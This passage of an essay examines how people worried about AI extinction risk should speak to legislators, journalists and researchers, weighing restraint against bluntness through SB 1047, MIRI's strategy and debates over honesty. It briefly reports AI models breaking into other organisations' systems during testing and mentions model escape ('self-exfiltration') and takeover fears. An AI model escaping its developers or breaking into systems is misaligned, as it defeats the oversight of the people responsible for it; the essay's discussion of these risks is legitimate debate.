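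Some advocates also fear that one clumsy speaker will damage the credibility of the rest. Someone who had talked to AI policy advocates while evaluating a grant described how this happens in a comment on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay against restraint. Newcomers meet with congressional staff and reveal that they don't know which proposals are feasible. The staff listen politely and laugh about it afterwards. Six months later, an established group brings a similar proposal and finds that the staff already associate it with fools. The commenter thought this does happen, and that it leads advocates to press one another to sound alike. But the newcomers lose credibility because they don't understand Congress, not because of how likely they think extinction is. Advocates who fear this outcome therefore have good reason to prepare for meetings, but little reason to hide their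 beliefs about the risk.

The same commenter suggested that people who lose credibility for a forecast might regain it when the forecast starts to come true, but wasn't sure that this happens in politics. Events since 2023 are a partial test of this idea.

### A forecast from 2023

Soon after the extinction statement, a person who shared its concerns worried in an online post that the warnings had succeeded too early. The writer thought AI able to threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty. Until then, the writer expected, people would enjoy the benefits of AI and suffer its ordinary harms, and by 2028 the fuss of 2023 would look a bit silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would be embarrassed and harder to persuade just as the danger became acute.

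The writer therefore wanted people to say that nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and that it could well take more than a decade. The writer also wanted them to avoid antagonising researchers who worked on present harms, since those researchers would probably look right in five years. One reader replied that AI would be so impressive by 2033 that nobody would think the warnings foolish. Another expected the opposite, because impressive products that seemed harmless would make the danger harder to believe in.

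For almost three years the forecast seemed accurate. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had "moved on" and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The July break-ins and the September warnings followed. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier opposed regulation as a roadblock in the race with China, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk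 that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

| What the writer expected in 2023 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interest in extinction fades if nothing dramatic happens | It had faded by March 2026 and returned in September |
| Ordinary harms come to matter more to the public | Partly true: in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres |
| Politicians who took the warnings seriously are embarrassed | Little sign of this, and more politicians joined them |
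| AI that could threaten humanity is still years away | Unresolved, but models had broken into other organisations' systems |

These events don't refute the writer's forecast, because it described what would happen in a quiet decade and the decade is no longer quiet. 2028 is also still more than a year away. The events do suggest that people who warn too early can quickly get a hearing again when evidence arrives. But we can't infer from them how long Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio would have had to wait if no model had broken into anything.

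Some listeners do hold past warnings against AI organizations. In *Some of All Fears*, a sceptical column, Sharp (2026) told readers to relax and cited OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs and his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. Only the caution about GPT-2 is old enough to count as a false alarm. Another person, who thought the charge of crying wolf was weak, asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one, but some replies cited past demands for strict rules on models that turned out to be harmless. Many people evidently hear a call for caution as a prediction of disaster, even when the speaker has made none.

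### Milder words and the precautions they win

Mild language sometimes goes with serious precautions. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to the September warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish". Yet he had joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let people turn off an AI system. California also passed a less demanding safety law the year after Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

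But a milder warning may lead to precautions against a different danger from the one that most worries the speaker. The commenter who had evaluated the grant thought that many policy advocates worried most about AI taking over but talked about biological weapons, because concern about them was easier to defend and to get others to take seriously. This is second-hand testimony, and the commenter guessed that some of these advocates would deny it. If it is right, the advocates were softening their views by talking about a nearer hazard because they feared losing credibility.

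If a legislator hears only about terrorists who want to make a virus, she might require companies to check who their customers are and to make their models refuse questions about viruses. Those rules would do very little about a model that gets out while its developer is testing it, before it has any customers. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

Advocates can also choose a danger because it polls well, but this is risky because public opinion changes. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has criticised warnings about AI since 2015, described a large British study of such messages. He reported that the message that AI will cause human extinction had largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better. An advocate who dropped extinction because of that study would have been talking about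 other dangers, such as the water used by data centres, when Coxon's post later reached 100 million views.

The claim about backlash is the hardest to test. Amodei blamed sensational voices for polarizing the issue, but the companies that lobbied against regulation had money at stake regardless of anyone's tone. In *VET*, a paper on how people talk about AI, Morris (2026) agrees that public debate has become polarized and that exaggeration harms people's understanding. She objects to exaggeration in hype and denial as well as in doom, so her argument doesn't apply to accurate statements that are frightening.

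A speaker can also warn of a danger without endorsing a particular remedy. One person who replied to the 2023 essay thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying climate change was a real risk, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. By analogy, AI researchers should say clearly that they expect a serious risk of catastrophe, without having to endorse a pause. The response to Coxon fits this fairly well. Members of both parties said the danger was serious but quickly divided over what to do, and Republican leaders in Congress showed no sign of urgency.

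### The case for bluntness

The opposite case also rests on four claims:

1. Listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.
2. Softened claims lead to weak policies.
3. Audiences notice when somebody is hiding something.
4. Withholding one's view is dishonest.

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for speaking bluntly in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thought listeners were very good at picking up on embarrassment, and were more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treated it as an obvious and serious threat.

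Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping everyone out in a process that could start in as little as three years. The guests had badly misjudged the official, but the official already held these views before the dinner, so the story doesn't show that speaking boldly can persuade someone who disagrees.

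His evidence from the book is better, because he reported the refusals too. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Famous strangers mostly didn't answer, and most elected officials and people who worked in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none was willing to do so in public. Blunt language evidently didn't offend these legislators, but they seem to have feared the consequences of being associated with it.

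The replies to Soares were mixed. One critic agreed that a speaker shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to present something as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots or is an ideologue, and they no longer feel free to ask "why do you think that?" The critic recommended stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts are harder to accept. For example, people can more easily believe that AI will be extremely important than that an AI might want to take what belongs to people.

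Soares accepted much of this and said he didn't want anyone to fake certainty. He worried more about people who can't decide whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%, and who sound so unsure that an official never learns they think the whole situation is reckless. Another reader replied that someone who puts the chance at 25% can't honestly just say "this should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. The reader compared this to Iranians who called for an end to the Shah's regime without saying enough about what should replace it.

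How confidently people speak about risk is separate from what they say about it. A researcher can say without embarrassment that the risk is 2% and deserves more attention, and another can mumble that it is 95%. Soares's remarks about social cues concern confidence, but he says in a footnote that by "cowardice" he means the content of what people say. One critic pointed out that the dinner story shows which beliefs the official was willing to hear, but little about how to express them.

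### The argument over SB 1047

Soares had advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that this advice was wrong because the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded instead that the drafters had been too timid. He quoted Cruz and JD Vance describing regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, which he took as a sign that they had never understood the bill to be about extinction. He thought a law looks "fishy" when it responds to the possible death of everyone by asking for annual reports.

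Soares admitted that each of them had read the same events as support for what they already believed. He also described the bill as little more than a reporting requirement, which understates it, because it would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. His critics asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. The companies and investors lobbying against it wouldn't have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. That claim is more defensible, but in making it he conceded the drafters' main point.

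The right choice may also have changed over time. The friend conceded that blunt language was working in 2025 but doubted it would have worked in 2023. Another reader, who had helped write a report mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI", and thought such caution was no longer necessary by 2025.

How blunt someone needs to be also depends on what she is asking for. Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained its approach in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which she published in May 2024. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Duleba gave three reasons for stating this directly:

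- Other organisations were already trying pragmatism, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down message in public.
- Audiences know when someone is manipulating them.
- Only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted.

The last reason is sound for MIRI, because a worldwide shutdown would be enormously expensive and no government would accept it to prevent something that "may present novel challenges". But a researcher who wants companies to let outsiders test their models is asking for much less, and a legislator might agree out of concern about biological weapons alone.

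MIRI also wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of positions that people consider politically safe. Duleba accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. If restrained organisations are still invited while MIRI makes moderate demands look reasonable by comparison, the two approaches could work better together than either would alone. But if the restrained organisations privately agree with MIRI, their public moderation makes MIRI look like a lone extremist.

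Since September 2026, blunt warnings have produced stronger proposals but not yet a strong federal law. In December, Sanders was still urging Congress to pause advanced AI, and said he understood that "some people will call me an alarmist".

### If the warnings are mistaken

Ng thinks this argument about tone is beside the point because the danger isn't real. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), he wrote that the doom scenarios are based more on science fiction than on science. He also thought incentives push people towards alarm. He had seen people start with mild statements, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time, partly because they felt obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This could be true of people who want a large public following, even if a civil servant or a junior professor has more reason to stay quiet.

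He based his case on what each policy would do rather than on motives, which he called hard to guess. His favourite comparison is nuclear power. He argued that overblown fears held it back, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution caused by other energy sources. If he is right about AI, a restrained campaign could do more damage than a blunt one, because it would be more likely to win costly, unnecessary rules.

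A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has to answer Ng with evidence, and neither a better tone nor candour can replace it. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* appreciated its honesty but objected that Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting how AI develops, and saw no reason why the final outcome should be easier to predict than the steps before it. Another commenter answered that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 better than the weather in two months. But climate scientists have physical models tested against past data, and nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence.

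Ng respects people who sincerely worry about extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and he checks whether an opponent's position is consistent. This supports the claim that audiences notice concealment, at least when they are experts who follow the debate closely. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because concealment that nobody notices can't be cited as an example.

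Sceptics also benefit when worried people speak plainly. Ng can argue with someone who says AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and might even change their mind, but he has little to dispute if they say only that AI raises important questions.

### Lying, misleading and tact

Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed as Gabe argued against restraint in their 2023 essay. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would already have stopped the race to AGI, and that if it continued, there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. In public, the same people praised responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, they were often told that most people in AI safety disagreed with their view that the race should stop. They called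 it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, and accused the worst offenders of doing it for influence.

Leahy and Gabe also wrote in the essay that people who feel stuck inside the Overton window are the window. In the threshold model, each person who waits for others to speak first also keeps somebody else waiting.

Several people objected to the word "lying". One compared the accused to somebody who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it might pass. That isn't dishonest unless she pretends $15 is what she really wants. Others denied holding the beliefs in question. One thought good scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them, could bring the risk below 5%, so praising them concealed nothing. Another was happy to say openly that they would press a button to stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, but didn't think it very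 important for everyone to say so.

Leahy and Gabe were probably wrong about some of the people they accused, and their definition of lying is broader than ordinary usage. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, expresses disappointment with readers who insisted that lies of omission aren't lies. But whether the listener ends up deceived matters more than whether we call it a lie. *Why People Love Leaders Who Lie* cites the researchers Huppert and Levine, who define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". This definition includes intentionally misleading people and dodging questions, so a person can be dishonest without saying anything false.

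This leaves plenty of room for tact, which means choosing the order and words that help a particular listener understand. The engineer with the leaking dam can begin with the seepage and explain the geology in plain words, as long as she tells the townspeople "one in twenty" before they go home. If she stops after the seepage because she knows that will reassure them, she has deceived them.

Whether a word is blunt sometimes depends on who hears it. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replying to Soares, explained that people who speak publicly for a large company have to avoid giving journalists a hostile headline. One way is to use jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from its data centre. Specialists at a technical conference will understand the term, but other listeners may not realise they have just heard about an escape. The researcher thought audiences should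 assume that company representatives aren't fully speaking their minds, and admitted that some listeners would draw wrong conclusions anyway. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there, although in hindsight there had often been nothing concrete to fear.

Direct questions leave less room for restraint. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked the policy expert Jason Matheny how great a risk AGI posed. He answered "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and recommended tests and audits. One person who commented on the 2023 essay thought this misrepresented how worried Matheny was, while another thought calling it a lie was a stretch. Nobody knows the probability, so his answer was true. But if he had a rough estimate, he could have told the senator more by giving it and saying how little he trusted it.

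### One belief and three audiences

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She could say any of these things:

- Softened: "Advanced AI raises long-term safety questions that deserve more research."
- Accurate: "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. That is my own judgement, and other experts give much higher and much lower figures."
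- Alarmist: "AI is going to kill us all within ten years."

She has to speak to a legislator, a newspaper and a technical conference. Each version could lead each audience to a different mistake:

| Audience | After the softened version | After the accurate version | After the alarmist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Nothing needs to happen this year | Scientists have measured the risk, as they might for a flood | Only a total halt could help, or there is no danger because the speaker is a crank |
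| Newspaper readers | Experts aren't very worried | Experts expect extinction, if the headline leaves out the 10% | Experts agree on the outcome and on the date |
| Technical conference | The speaker has no definite view | The 10% came out of a model or a dataset | The speaker can't handle uncertainty, so her other work is suspect too |

The accurate version can also mislead people, but the researcher can reduce that risk without changing her claim. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters story, quoted Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, but the headline left out the number and said only that Anthropic researchers "warn of human extinction". Hubinger had put the danger in one sentence and the number in another, which made them easy to separate. If the researcher says "a one in ten chance of extinction", an editor will find it harder to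 drop the number.

The legislator mostly needs to know what kind of number the 10% is and what to do about it. The researcher can explain that it is an informed guess, that many of her colleagues would choose a lower number, and that outside testing would be worth its cost even at 1%. She should also say which danger the tests are for, because the legislator may otherwise write a law aimed at a different one, such as terrorism.

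At the conference, she can show where the 10% comes from. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that somebody builds an AI capable of overpowering humanity within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. Multiplied together, these come to

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

A colleague who accepts the other two numbers but puts the chance of losing control at 4% gets 1% overall. The two of them now know they disagree about control and can discuss the evidence on it. All three inputs are still guesses, and she should say so, because multiplying them makes the result look more scientific than it is.

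These three speeches would sound quite different, but only because of tact. The researcher can check this by imagining that the legislator reads the newspaper interview and watches a recording of the conference talk. The legislator might find the talk tedious, but she shouldn't be surprised by how dangerous the researcher thinks AI is, as she would be if she had heard the softened version.
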